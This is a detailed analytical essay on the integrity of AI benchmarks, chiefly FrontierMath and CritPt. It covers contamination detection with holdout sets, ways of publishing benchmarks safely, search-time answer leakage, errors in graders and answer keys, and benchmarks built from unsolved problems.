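If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on problems whose solutions were withheld, the developer may have used the solutions it saw, deliberately or not. The comparison is fair only if the two groups of problems are equally hard. Besiroglu and colleagues say that Epoch chose the 50 withheld solutions at random, so any difference in difficulty should be due to chance.

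Few benchmarks make this comparison possible. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that designers set aside a random share of the items when they create a benchmark and release those items separately or on request. It notes that four well-known tests, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have no such set, so researchers who suspect contamination have to rely on indirect evidence.

A small holdout set can detect only a large effect. Suppose there are $n_1$ held-out problems and $n_2$ shared ones, and the model has the same chance $p$ of solving a problem from either group. The gap between its two scores will then vary by chance, with a standard error of

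$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

With 50 held-out problems, 240 shared ones and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points. A gap is usually considered statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Here, the gap would have to be about 1.96 standard errors, or 15 points.

If access to the solutions raised the model's score on the shared problems by 15 points, the test would detect the increase only about half the time. The increase would have to be about 22 points for the test to detect it four times in five. The test would usually miss a 10-point increase, which would raise the overall score by about 8 points.

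Holding out more of the 290 problems makes a small gap only slightly easier to detect. Even with an equal split of 145 problems per group, the gap must be at least 11.5 points to be detectable. Detecting a gap of 5 points would require nearly 770 problems in each group, far more than FrontierMath has.

Epoch has published several such comparisons for OpenAI's models. The figures in the last column come from applying Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, to the published scores.

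| Model and problems | Solutions shared with OpenAI | Held out | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | About 20% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | About 7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | About 3% |

The gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction contamination would produce, but Epoch AI points out that it isn't statistically significant. The result is compatible both with no advantage and with an advantage of more than 20 points.

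In Tier 4, the models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI didn't have, than on the shared ones. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's scores that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model was tuned to the shared problems. That is right, but the large gap in favour of the held-out problems suggests that they may have been easier, which could hide a real advantage on the shared ones. The two Tier 4 results also aren't independent evidence, because both models faced the same 48 problems and probably solved many of the same ones.

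Scores from other developers' models would help to separate these explanations. Google, for example, has none of the solutions. If its models did equally well on both groups in Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI's 10-point gap would look more suspicious. If they had the same gap, it would probably mean that the held-out problems are harder. This comparison works even if the two groups differ in difficulty, as they may in Tier 4.

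The holdout set for Tiers 1 to 3 is also limited because OpenAI has all the problem statements. It could ask mathematicians to solve them, or train on solutions from a stronger model, and so gain an advantage on the held-out problems too. The 20 held-out Tier 4 problems were better protected at first, but Epoch has since sent them to OpenAI's servers in several tests. They remain a clean test for later models only if OpenAI doesn't use what it received.

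A model that solves nearly every problem will score about the same on the held-out problems as on the rest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which means it failed at most about one problem. If that score includes the held-out problems, the model must have solved nearly all of them without their reference solutions, which is better evidence of ability than any comparison between the two groups.

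### Publishing problems but not answers

A benchmark can publish its problems and keep only the answers secret. Zhu and colleagues do this for 70 of CritPt's 71 challenges and publish the full solution to the remaining one as an example. Developers can run their models on the challenges and submit the answers to an online grading server, which compares them with the private solutions.

Under this system every developer gets the same access to the problems, and physicists can read them and judge how hard or realistic they are. The problems don't have to be kept secret from the company running the model. But anyone can solve a published challenge and post the solution, and a developer can pay experts to solve all 70. The server also receives only the answers, so the organisers can't tell whether a model produced them unaided or how many attempts it took, unless they also control the test run.

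The server's replies give away some information too. If it reports the number of correct answers, a developer can change one answer, resubmit, and see whether the total goes up. Finding a 12-digit number this way would take far too many attempts, but a set of seven yes/no questions that earns credit only if all seven are right would take at most 128. Answers that are hard to guess are therefore also hard to extract from the server, and a limit on submissions protects the few that are easier to guess.

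If designers publish the answers, a canary string in the file can help developers filter it out of training data and can also reveal contamination. A model that reproduces the string has probably trained on a file containing it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, includes a canary string.

Encryption offers somewhat stronger protection. Jacovi and colleagues recommend encrypting public test data and releasing it under a licence that forbids people to distribute altered copies. The password can be public, because the encryption only needs to stop programs that automatically collect text from the web. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is distributed in a password-protected archive. But the encryption no longer helps once somebody uploads a readable copy.

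### Randomised answers

*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2025) proposes a way to publish answers that can expose models trained on them. Benchmark designers change each question so that it has several correct answers, pick one at random, and publish only that one as the reference answer.

For example, the question might be to find the last digit of $7^{100}$, toss a coin, and add 1 if it comes up heads. Both 1 and 2 are then valid answers. If the published answer is 2, a model that solves the problem has a 50% chance of matching it. Even a perfect model should score about 50% on a benchmark of such questions, because mathematical ability doesn't help it predict the designers' coin tosses. A model that scores well above 50% has probably seen the published answers.

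How far above 50% a score must be to suggest memorised answers depends on the number of questions. With 200 questions, a perfect model's score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the model would score 60% or more only about 0.3% of the time. With 50 questions, it would do so about 10% of the time, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence.

A contaminated model can also stay below the ceiling. Suppose a model has memorised the published answers to a share $m$ of the questions and can solve a share $s$ of the others. Its expected score is

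$$m + (1-m)\,\frac{s}{2}.$$

If $s$ is 40%, the score passes 50% only when $m$ is above 37.5%. A weak model could therefore gain a lot from memorised answers without the test detecting it. The test becomes more sensitive as models improve, because their scores without memorised answers are closer to the ceiling.

Ishida and colleagues tested the method by training models on randomised versions of existing benchmarks, and found that it detected the contamination across a range of models and training methods. However, the method makes a benchmark less precise, because coin tosses add noise to every score and halving the scale makes it harder to tell good models apart. The published answers also still reveal some information, since anyone who sees the answer 2 in the example knows that the true last digit is 1 or 2. Allowing more possible answers per question would hide the true answer better,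 but would lower the maximum score further.

### Data that models can read but not learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) proposes releasing questions in a form that works for testing but not for training. The method relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text. As the model reads a question, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which are stored in a "KV cache". To write an answer, the model needs the cache and one more list of numbers, but not the text. Standard training needs the text because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it.

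Al-Lawati and colleagues therefore want designers to replace the text of each question with the stored keys and values from every layer and the model's internal state at the last token, just before the final layer. The designers would publish the reference answer alongside these numbers. It can be in plain text, because a model should learn very little from it without the question.

For this to work, it must be impractical to recover the question from the published numbers, and a model must perform about as well with the numbers as with the text. The numbers must also work for other models, but one model cannot directly use another's cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that designers encode the questions with a widely used "anchor model", and that evaluators then translate the result for the model they want to test. Earlier experiments give the idea some support, since researchers have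 joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a simple trained connection with little loss of performance.

For Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, the cache file for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, though compression could reduce that to about 350 megabytes. The method suits questions with a single prompt and answer better than tests in which a model interacts with its surroundings. It also requires access to the model's internals, so an evaluator couldn't use it through an ordinary API.

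Secrecy is the more serious problem. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have already reconstructed text from KV caches, though this works much less well on newer designs. Hiding the question also conflicts with keeping the test accurate, because a model that uses the cache to behave as if it had read the question should also be able to repeat the question when asked. A cheater might not even need the text, since they could load the cache and adjust the model until it produced the published answer.

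The method looks more promising against accidental contamination, because ordinary training software wouldn't read the files as text. Nobody has yet tried the complete system. The proposal relies on other groups' experiments with its parts, and Al-Lawati and colleagues call for further work to develop and test it.

### Answers found during a test

A model that can search the web may find published answers even if they weren't in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested search agents on the benchmarks HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark, including its answers, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

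When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole benchmark was less than half a point. Further experiments suggested that answers might also leak from other sources, so blocking one site may not be enough. *Search-Time Data Contamination* warns that when millions of test queries are sent to the web, even small leaks can shorten a benchmark's useful life.

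Wang and colleagues measured the problem on six medical tests. They ran an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch with and without web search, and checked whether it had opened a page containing both the question and its answer.

| Test | Search off | Search on | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical questions | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
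| MedXpertQA | 28.4% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Finding the answer had a clear effect on individual questions. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. (The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted having no provisional answer as a mistake.)

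Still, leaks explain only part of the benefit from searching. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, although the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. On MedMCQA, search added 15 points, and the agent correctly answered 95% of the questions for which it found leaks. Without search, it got 72.5% of the whole test right. If it would have done equally well on the questions with leaks, then leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points.

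Wang and colleagues say that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on HLE. This figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions where the search results showed no sign of benchmark files or exam sites. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty, or leaks that the researchers' automatic check missed. The check found 83% of the leaks on the one test where they measured this.

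A high leak rate doesn't necessarily mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA items, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same items, apparently because it searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. On a test made from PubMed articles, Valyu's leak rate was 78%.

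Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents to search, and publishing a record of what each agent reads. Restricting searches is particularly important for tests built from real events. The US standards agency NIST points out that some benchmarks may consist of past software bugs, and an agent with internet access can look up how programmers fixed them. An agent can do this even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

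FrontierMath and CritPt avoid this problem because their answers aren't online, though CritPt's protection lasts only until someone posts solutions to its published challenges.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether the problems are as hard or original as the designers believe, and mistakes can remain for a long time. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, more than a year and a half after the launch. A mathematician who doubts a score can't rerun the test and has to trust Epoch's account. Epoch sometimes has financial ties to the developers it tests. For example, xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4, although Epoch signed no nondisclosure agreement and kept the right to publish the results whatever they were.

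Al-Lawati and colleagues add that private testing limits how often developers can measure their models, and that the cost puts open-source projects at a disadvantage. With FrontierMath, access is unequal even among the large companies. OpenAI can test any experimental model on hundreds of problems with their solutions, as often as it likes. Google and Anthropic have to wait for Epoch to run a test, and Epoch can't give them the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI's access would be an advantage even if it never trained on the problems.

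Running the test in a secure computing environment can reduce the need for trust. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the problems, and neither sees the other's material. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe an existing system, TRUCE, that works this way and also checks the quality of the problems. It would prevent developers from seeing problems sent through their APIs, but they would have to be willing to load their models' weights into it.

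Secrecy also doesn't protect against every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds and concludes that a private test set addresses only one. For instance, designers can't guarantee in advance that a model won't pick up answers during a test run, and whoever publishes the score is best placed to report if this happens. But the distinctions are hard to apply. When two outside readers used them to classify published documents, their agreement was mostly poor.

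The case for keeping problems secret weakens as models solve more of them. While models fail most of the problems, a leak could inflate their scores a lot. Once they solve nearly all of them, as GPT-6 Astra does on Tier 4, a leak could raise scores only slightly, and publishing the problems would let mathematicians check the answers and study how models reached them. Epoch can't decide alone to publish the problems that OpenAI commissioned and owns.

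## Grading against a hidden answer and errors in the answer key

Very few people have seen FrontierMath's answer key. The accuracy of a score depends on whether that key is correct and whether the grading program recognises a right answer in whatever form the model submits it.

### A FrontierMath run

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath with its own code in Inspect, a framework for testing language models. According to Epoch AI, a run begins with a single prompt containing the rules, the problem and the required answer type. The answer is often a whole number or an object from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The prompt also includes advice to plan first and to check the answer against every condition of the problem.

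Each call to the Python tool can run for at most 30 seconds and returns only what the code prints. Nothing is saved between calls, so a model that needs an earlier result has to copy it into the new code. A search that takes an hour would have to be split into at least 120 pieces, which gives some protection against brute force.

Everything the model reads and writes counts towards the million-token limit. The model must submit an answer when it reaches 660,000 tokens, so that it doesn't run out before answering.

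The model must name its submitted function `answer()`. For the public problem about the polynomial of degree 19, it could submit this:

```python
def answer():
    a, b = 2, 19
    for _ in range(18):
        a, b = b, 19*b - a
    return b
```

The function relies on a rule that connects the polynomials $p_n(x) = 2\,T_n(x/2)$ of different degrees:

$$p_{n+1}(x) = x\,p_n(x) - p_{n-1}(x), \qquad p_0 = 2,\quad p_1 = x.$$

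With $x = 19$, eighteen steps lead to the 25-digit value of $p_{19}(19)$. Epoch's program runs the function and compares the result with the reference answer. A function with the 25 digits written into it would get the point, but one that took 31 seconds to compute them would get nothing.

### CritPt's grader

CritPt's answers are harder to grade than whole numbers because they include many long formulas, which can be written in many ways.

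Zhu and colleagues collect each answer in two steps. The model first solves the problem in ordinary text and formulas. They then prompt it to put its final answer into a code template. This keeps the model from converting its work to code too early, which could distort the calculation. The grader allows only a few Python libraries, filters out unsafe operations and stops the code after 30 seconds, unless the expert who wrote the problem has allowed more time.

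The next step depends on the type of answer. For numbers, the grader applies the expert's tolerance. For formulas, it uses SymPy to test whether the two expressions are equal, then tries to simplify them, and finally applies routines written for that kind of expression. If a formula has too many equivalent forms for this to work reliably, the answer must be a Python function instead, which the grader runs on test cases.

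An olympiad problem from another benchmark, Omni-MATH, shows why formulas are difficult. The reference answer is a sum, and GPT-5 gave a much shorter expression:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1) \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets on the right mean rounding up. The two are equal for every positive whole number $n$, but this isn't obvious. Two mathematicians confirmed it with the help of several language models.

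Test cases would make the comparison much easier, but a grader that checked only the first four values of $n$ could accept a wrong answer. Both expressions give 1, 2, 4 and 7 for those values, and so does the incorrect expression $1 + n(n-1)/2$. It first differs at $n = 5$, where it gives 11 instead of 10.

CritPt's online server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, at most ten times a day per account, and returns the share it marked correct. A developer therefore can't tell whether the server has marked a right answer wrong.

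### When the grader is wrong

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six physics benchmarks. The physicists sorted apparent failures into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grader, and faults in the problem or its reference answer.

One PHYBench task was to find the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth on top. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball. The reference answer was $\sqrt6\,P/18$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by $\sqrt6$ gives the second, so the answers are equal, but the grader gave no credit.

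On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, including PHYBench, the physicists attributed only 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model. Rule-based graders caused most of the other failures on two of these benchmarks. After Ansari and colleagues changed the grader and dropped faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench and from 13.0% to 94.6% on PRISM-Physics. The new scores may be slightly too high, because the physicists checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so they would have missed a wrong answer that matched a wrong key.

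A language model can replace the fixed rules if it is good enough at mathematics. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared how two such judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, graded five leading models' answers to olympiad-level problems. The makers of Omni-MATH had trained Omni-Judge for this purpose.

Switching the judge from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The choice of judge mattered most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored three models 7 to 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and scored the other two models 2 to 4 points higher.

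The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Excluding those where the benchmark itself was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. The disagreements covered only 8% of the 4,181 problems, so Omni-Judge's overall error rate on GPT-5's answers was probably around 7%, plus any cases where both judges made the same mistake.

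In 14 of the 100 cases, the benchmark was at fault. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference answer lists only four pairs, the largest being $(3,1)$ and its mirror image. But $(9,2)$ also works, because 17 divides 85, and there are infinitely many others. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the reference answer as correct, marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for bad reasons.

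### The dispute over CritPt's scores

The largest discrepancy that Ansari and colleagues found was on CritPt. The testing company Artificial Analysis had used the official server and reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so their physicists worked out their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. The model scored 82.6% on those 56 before they repaired any of the problems, and 87.5% on the 54 that they kept after repairs.

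The gap can't be due to the choice of challenges, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed all 14 that the physicists left out. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which they consider consistent with the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That is plausible, but wrong answers in the official key would have the same effect, as would leniency in the language model they used to compare answers. Differences in the tools available to the tested model could also matter. Separating these causes would require the official key and the individual gradings.

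CritPt now has a second version. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 70 problems in it, and the company uses the 40 hardest in its main index.

### The FrontierMath audit

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample of problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. They compared this to the error rate of ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, and promised more expert review and larger rewards for people who found mistakes.

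On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but said it would finish a thorough human review before publishing new scores. It released the corrected benchmark as version 2 on 12 June.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
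| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final count was higher than the first estimate, so the month of further review must have found additional errors. Epoch's changelog gives the number of changes in each tier but doesn't describe the individual errors, most of which are in private problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the release, calls them "small but critical". Epoch was able to repair 135 of the 147 faulty problems, which supports that description. In Tier 4, however, it removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems, perhaps because a mistake in a short research project is harder to repair than one in a more routine calculation.

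The kinds of fault that Ansari and colleagues found in physics can probably occur in mathematics too. A reference answer can be wrong. The conditions can contradict each other or leave out an assumption the solver needs. The wording can allow two readings that lead to different answers.

The first estimate was too low by a factor of about eight, so if the error rate was the same in 2024, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. This comparison is rough, since the set of problems grew in the meantime and Epoch may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. Errors are easy to miss because these problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who finds the author's solution convincing can overlook a wrong sign. A language model can solve a problem from scratch many times, and a mathematician can then examine the cases where its answer differs from the author's.

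### Why one slip is enough

The features that make an answer hard to guess also make it easy for the author to get wrong. In a well-designed problem, every intermediate result affects the final number, so any mistake in the author's working affects it too. If an author has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 30 steps, and any mistake changes the final answer, the key has a 26% chance of being wrong.

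A sign error in the degree-19 polynomial problem could easily go unnoticed. If the author wrote a plus sign instead of the minus sign in the rule for $p_{n+1}$, the answer would be about $2.08 \times 10^{24}$ instead of $1.88 \times 10^{24}$. Both numbers have 25 digits and neither looks wrong. The author could catch the error by checking the coefficient on $x$, which would be 19 instead of −19. If the problem had asked only for the polynomial's degree, the error would not have changed the answer.

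Once such a number is in the key, no correct solver can match it. Let $e$ be the share of problems with an unmatchable reference answer, and let $s$ be the share of the sound problems that a model solves. Ignoring lucky guesses, its expected score is

$$(1-e)\,s,$$

and even a perfect model can't score more than $1-e$. The share of its failures that are really the key's fault is

$$\frac{e}{1-(1-e)\,s}.$$

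The table compares the error rate estimated at launch with the rate found in 2026. The 2026 rate is an upper limit for $e$, because some of the 147 faulty problems may have had usable answers despite flawed wording.

| Sound problems solved | Score if $e$ = 5% | Failures due to the key | Score if $e$ = 42% | Failures due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 6% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% | 29% | 59% |
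| 90% | 85.5% | 34% | 52% | 88% |

Errors in the answer key can greatly lower a strong model's score but hardly affect a weak model's, because a weak model would fail most of those problems anyway. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 145 of the 290 shared and held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 50%. If all 128 faulty problems in those tiers were private and had answers that no model could match, only 162 could be solved, and its 50% score would mean it had solved about 90% of them.

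The same arithmetic applies when authors keep only problems that a model fails, as the groups did at the Berkeley meeting. A draft with a wrong answer always passes this filter. If 5% of the drafts are faulty and the model can solve half of the sound ones, about 10% of the remaining problems will be faulty. CritPt's designers tried to avoid selecting problems by how a particular model behaved, though more to keep comparisons between models fair than to reduce errors in the key.

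The physics audit directly measured how much repairs can change a score. CMT-Benchmark has 50 problems on the theory of condensed matter, such as solids and liquids. Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of them and dropped one. With the same grader before and after, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so nearly all of the rise must come from the repairs, apart from chance variation between runs.

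### What happened to scores and rankings

Digital Applied reports that version 2 of FrontierMath raised scores for all models and left the rankings largely unchanged. This is consistent with the formula. When no model can match the answer in the key, they all lose the same problem, so their scores fall by a similar proportion and their order changes little. Omni-Judge's mistakes, by contrast, depended on how each model wrote its answers, so they affected the ranking.

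Errors in the answer key also shrink the gaps between models. If one model solves 60% of the sound problems and another solves 90%, an $e$ of 42% reduces the 30-point lead to about 17 points.

On Tier 4, GPT-5.5's reported score rose from 35% to 73%, too large a rise to come from the corrections alone. The old score was 17 correct answers out of 48 private problems. According to Epoch AI, Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so the new score is 30 correct answers out of 41 private problems.

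If GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the 12 corrected problems, and none of its 17 correct answers were to problems that Epoch removed, its score would rise only to 17 out of 41, or 41%, because the total is smaller. In the best case, it failed all 12 before the correction and solved all 12 afterwards, which would give it 29 correct answers, or 71%. That is still one fewer than the reported 30.

The best case is also unlikely. If the model solved corrected and unchanged problems at the same rate, its 30 correct answers would include about 9 of the 12 corrected problems and 21 of the 29 unchanged ones. It had solved at most 17 of those 29 before. The corrections and removals therefore explain most of the rise, but about four correct answers probably came from something else. This could be chance, since GPT-5 Pro solved partly different problems in its two runs on the old Tier 4, or a difference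 in test settings, such as a longer limit on the model's thinking.

Version 2 also changes how to read older results, such as GPT-5's 1,000 failed attempts at ten unsolved problems. If the ten were typical, about four were faulty. The true number may well be higher, because a problem with a wrong answer key is more likely to remain unsolved. So the failures are weaker evidence than they seemed that the problems were beyond GPT-5's ability.

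### How long answers help to find errors

Guess-resistant answers can help an auditor find errors in the answer key. Two solvers who make unrelated mistakes will almost never arrive at the same 20-digit number, so if several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, they have probably either found the right answer or made the same mistake.

Models can agree on a wrong answer because they share a mistake. On the Tier 4 problem where models kept making the same false assumption, a vote among them could have replaced a correct answer in the key with a wrong one. Agreement among models can help a mathematician decide which answers to check, but somebody still has to check the argument.

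By the same reasoning, high scores are evidence that the answer key is correct. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference answers to nearly all of the Tier 4 problems. It is unlikely to have made the same mistake as a problem's author by chance, so those answers are probably right. The evidence would be stronger for problems whose solutions OpenAI has never had.

Errors in an old answer key could help detect contamination. If a model returns a long number that only the author's slip could have produced, it may have been exposed to the old key. An easy mistake to make would be weaker evidence, because the model could have made it independently.

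Models can now also dispute individual reference answers. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) discusses TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Suvrat Raju, a physicist and one of the benchmark's authors, describes the model disputing the answer key in an account that Tabarrok introduces. When a model is this accurate, its disagreement with the key is a good reason to check the key.

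### Errors that nobody could see

One of FrontierMath's first public sample problems, about a conjecture by Emil Artin, had a nonsensical formula in its statement. A reader reported the error in early 2025, some months after the launch, and apparently nobody had told the problem's author before. The reader cited it in the discussion around *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* as a reason to doubt that mathematicians would look at the samples and tell others how hard the benchmark was.

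The problem's author agreed that the formula was nonsense, and Epoch fixed it. But the author thought calling the whole problem nonsense went too far, because models had tried approaches that gave approximately the right answer, so they seemed to have understood what was meant. Models may therefore have lost few points because of the flaw. The error was on a public page for months before it was found.

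Errors in the private problems were even harder to notice. When the answer key was wrong, a correct answer was marked as a failure, and anyone who saw only the total score could not tell it from a real one. In 2024, models failed 98% of the benchmark, so there was little reason to suspect the key.

Publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it, though. Omni-MATH's 4,428 problems come from public competitions, and many of their faults were obvious to anyone who read them. One problem asks for the perimeter of a figure that isn't there. To produce a corrected version, Omni-MATH-2, a mathematician went through the whole collection twice. Ballon and colleagues report that this led to edits in 647 problems, or 14.6%. They also tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading against a final answer:

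- 115 ask for a proof, although the reference answer may be no more than a statement that the claim is true.
- 61 originally came with an image.
- 54 ask for an estimate. In one case, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the competition's rules, but the judge marked it wrong.
- 25 should be deleted, for example because they are empty, duplicates, or contain their own solution.

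GPT-5 responded to 28 of the 61 image problems by pointing out that information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong.

A model can also get credit on a faulty problem without reasoning. One such problem is to find the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem of a particular 2023 competition. Nobody can work that out without the question papers, but GPT-5 gave the right answer. Ballon and colleagues take this as a sign that the material may have leaked into its training data.

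The edits did not include a systematic check of the reference answers, so 14.6% isn't comparable with FrontierMath's 42%. Ballon and colleagues found the wrong answers only because two judges happened to disagree about them.

### Selecting a cleaner set

Repairing a problem takes an expert who understands it, so it is easier to keep the sound problems and drop the rest. The original Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who, according to Epoch AI, competed for a $500,000 prize pool. With so many authors and subjects, checking every answer is a large task. Ansari and colleagues started with 202 of its physics questions and ended with 116 in their corrected set. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

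HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis asks each question once and has a language model compare the answer with the reference answer. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on both the language model and the reference answers.

Removing faulty questions makes a benchmark look easier than it should if reviewers look mainly at questions that models fail, because the faulty questions that models happen to get "right" stay in. Repairing questions avoids this problem. FrontierMath corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which kept nearly all of the original material but required mathematicians who could repair research-level problems.

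Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026. The project, run by Epoch AI, audits AI benchmarks and aims to provide a consistent source of information about their quality. Its search page labels each reviewed benchmark "verified", "flawed" or "not enough information". The last label is useful because, without it, a reader might take the absence of known errors as a sign of quality. A reader could have made this mistake with FrontierMath, which had no known errors until May 2026.

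## Unsolved problems with checkable solutions

A secret answer key can leak, and outsiders can't correct its errors. A benchmark of unsolved problems has no answer key, so a model can't memorise or look up the answers. Grading is difficult, though, because there is no known answer to compare a submission with.

Designers choose problems with a generator-verifier gap, meaning that solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Until August 2026, nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are more than $10^{134,000}$ ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to try, but a program can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

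### A polynomial with prescribed symmetries

One of the best-known problems in Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems was to find a polynomial of degree 23. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* specifies that the polynomial's coefficients must be whole numbers with fewer than 100 digits and that its Galois group must be the Mathieu group $M_{23}$.

The Galois group of a polynomial is the set of rearrangements of its roots that keep every algebraic relation between them true. For instance, the four roots of $x^4-2$ form two pairs that each add up to zero. A rearrangement that split a pair would break that relation. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the four roots, 8 keep the pairs together, and these make up the Galois group.

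There are about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ ways to rearrange 23 roots. $M_{23}$ is a particular collection of 10,200,960 of them, or about one in 2.5 quadrillion. It is one of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which are building blocks of symmetry that don't belong to any infinite family. Mathematicians solved the problem for the other 25 decades ago, but could not solve it for $M_{23}$.

A candidate polynomial is quick to check because simple tests rule out the wrong ones. One test is to factor the polynomial while keeping only remainders after division by a chosen prime. For all but a few primes, the degrees of the factors are the cycle lengths of one of the rearrangements of the roots in the Galois group. There are 1,255 possible combinations of cycle lengths for 23 roots, but the members of $M_{23}$ produce only 12 of them. A typical polynomial of degree 23, whose Galois group contains every rearrangement,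 matches one of the 12 for only about 6% of primes, so testing two primes rejects all but about 0.3% of such polynomials. If a candidate keeps passing, the algebra system Magma can compute its Galois group exactly.

Search fails because almost every polynomial has the full group, and nothing tells a search program that it is getting closer. If it changed one coefficient of a correct solution by 1, the result would normally have the full group again. The solution with the smallest coefficients found so far begins and ends like this:

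$$x^{23}+46x^{21}-598x^{20}+1679x^{19}-\cdots+1243077066.$$

Its longest coefficient has 11 digits. There are about $10^{248}$ polynomials of the same form with coefficients no longer than that.

Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, found this polynomial in a different way. The standard method is to look for a geometric object with the required symmetries. It works most easily when the conditions on that object leave exactly one possibility, but no conditions of the usual kind do so for $M_{23}$. They chose the conditions that left the fewest possibilities, seven, and computed all of them numerically. One of the seven can be described using rational numbers alone, though they might have expected that none could, and they have no conceptual explanation for this.

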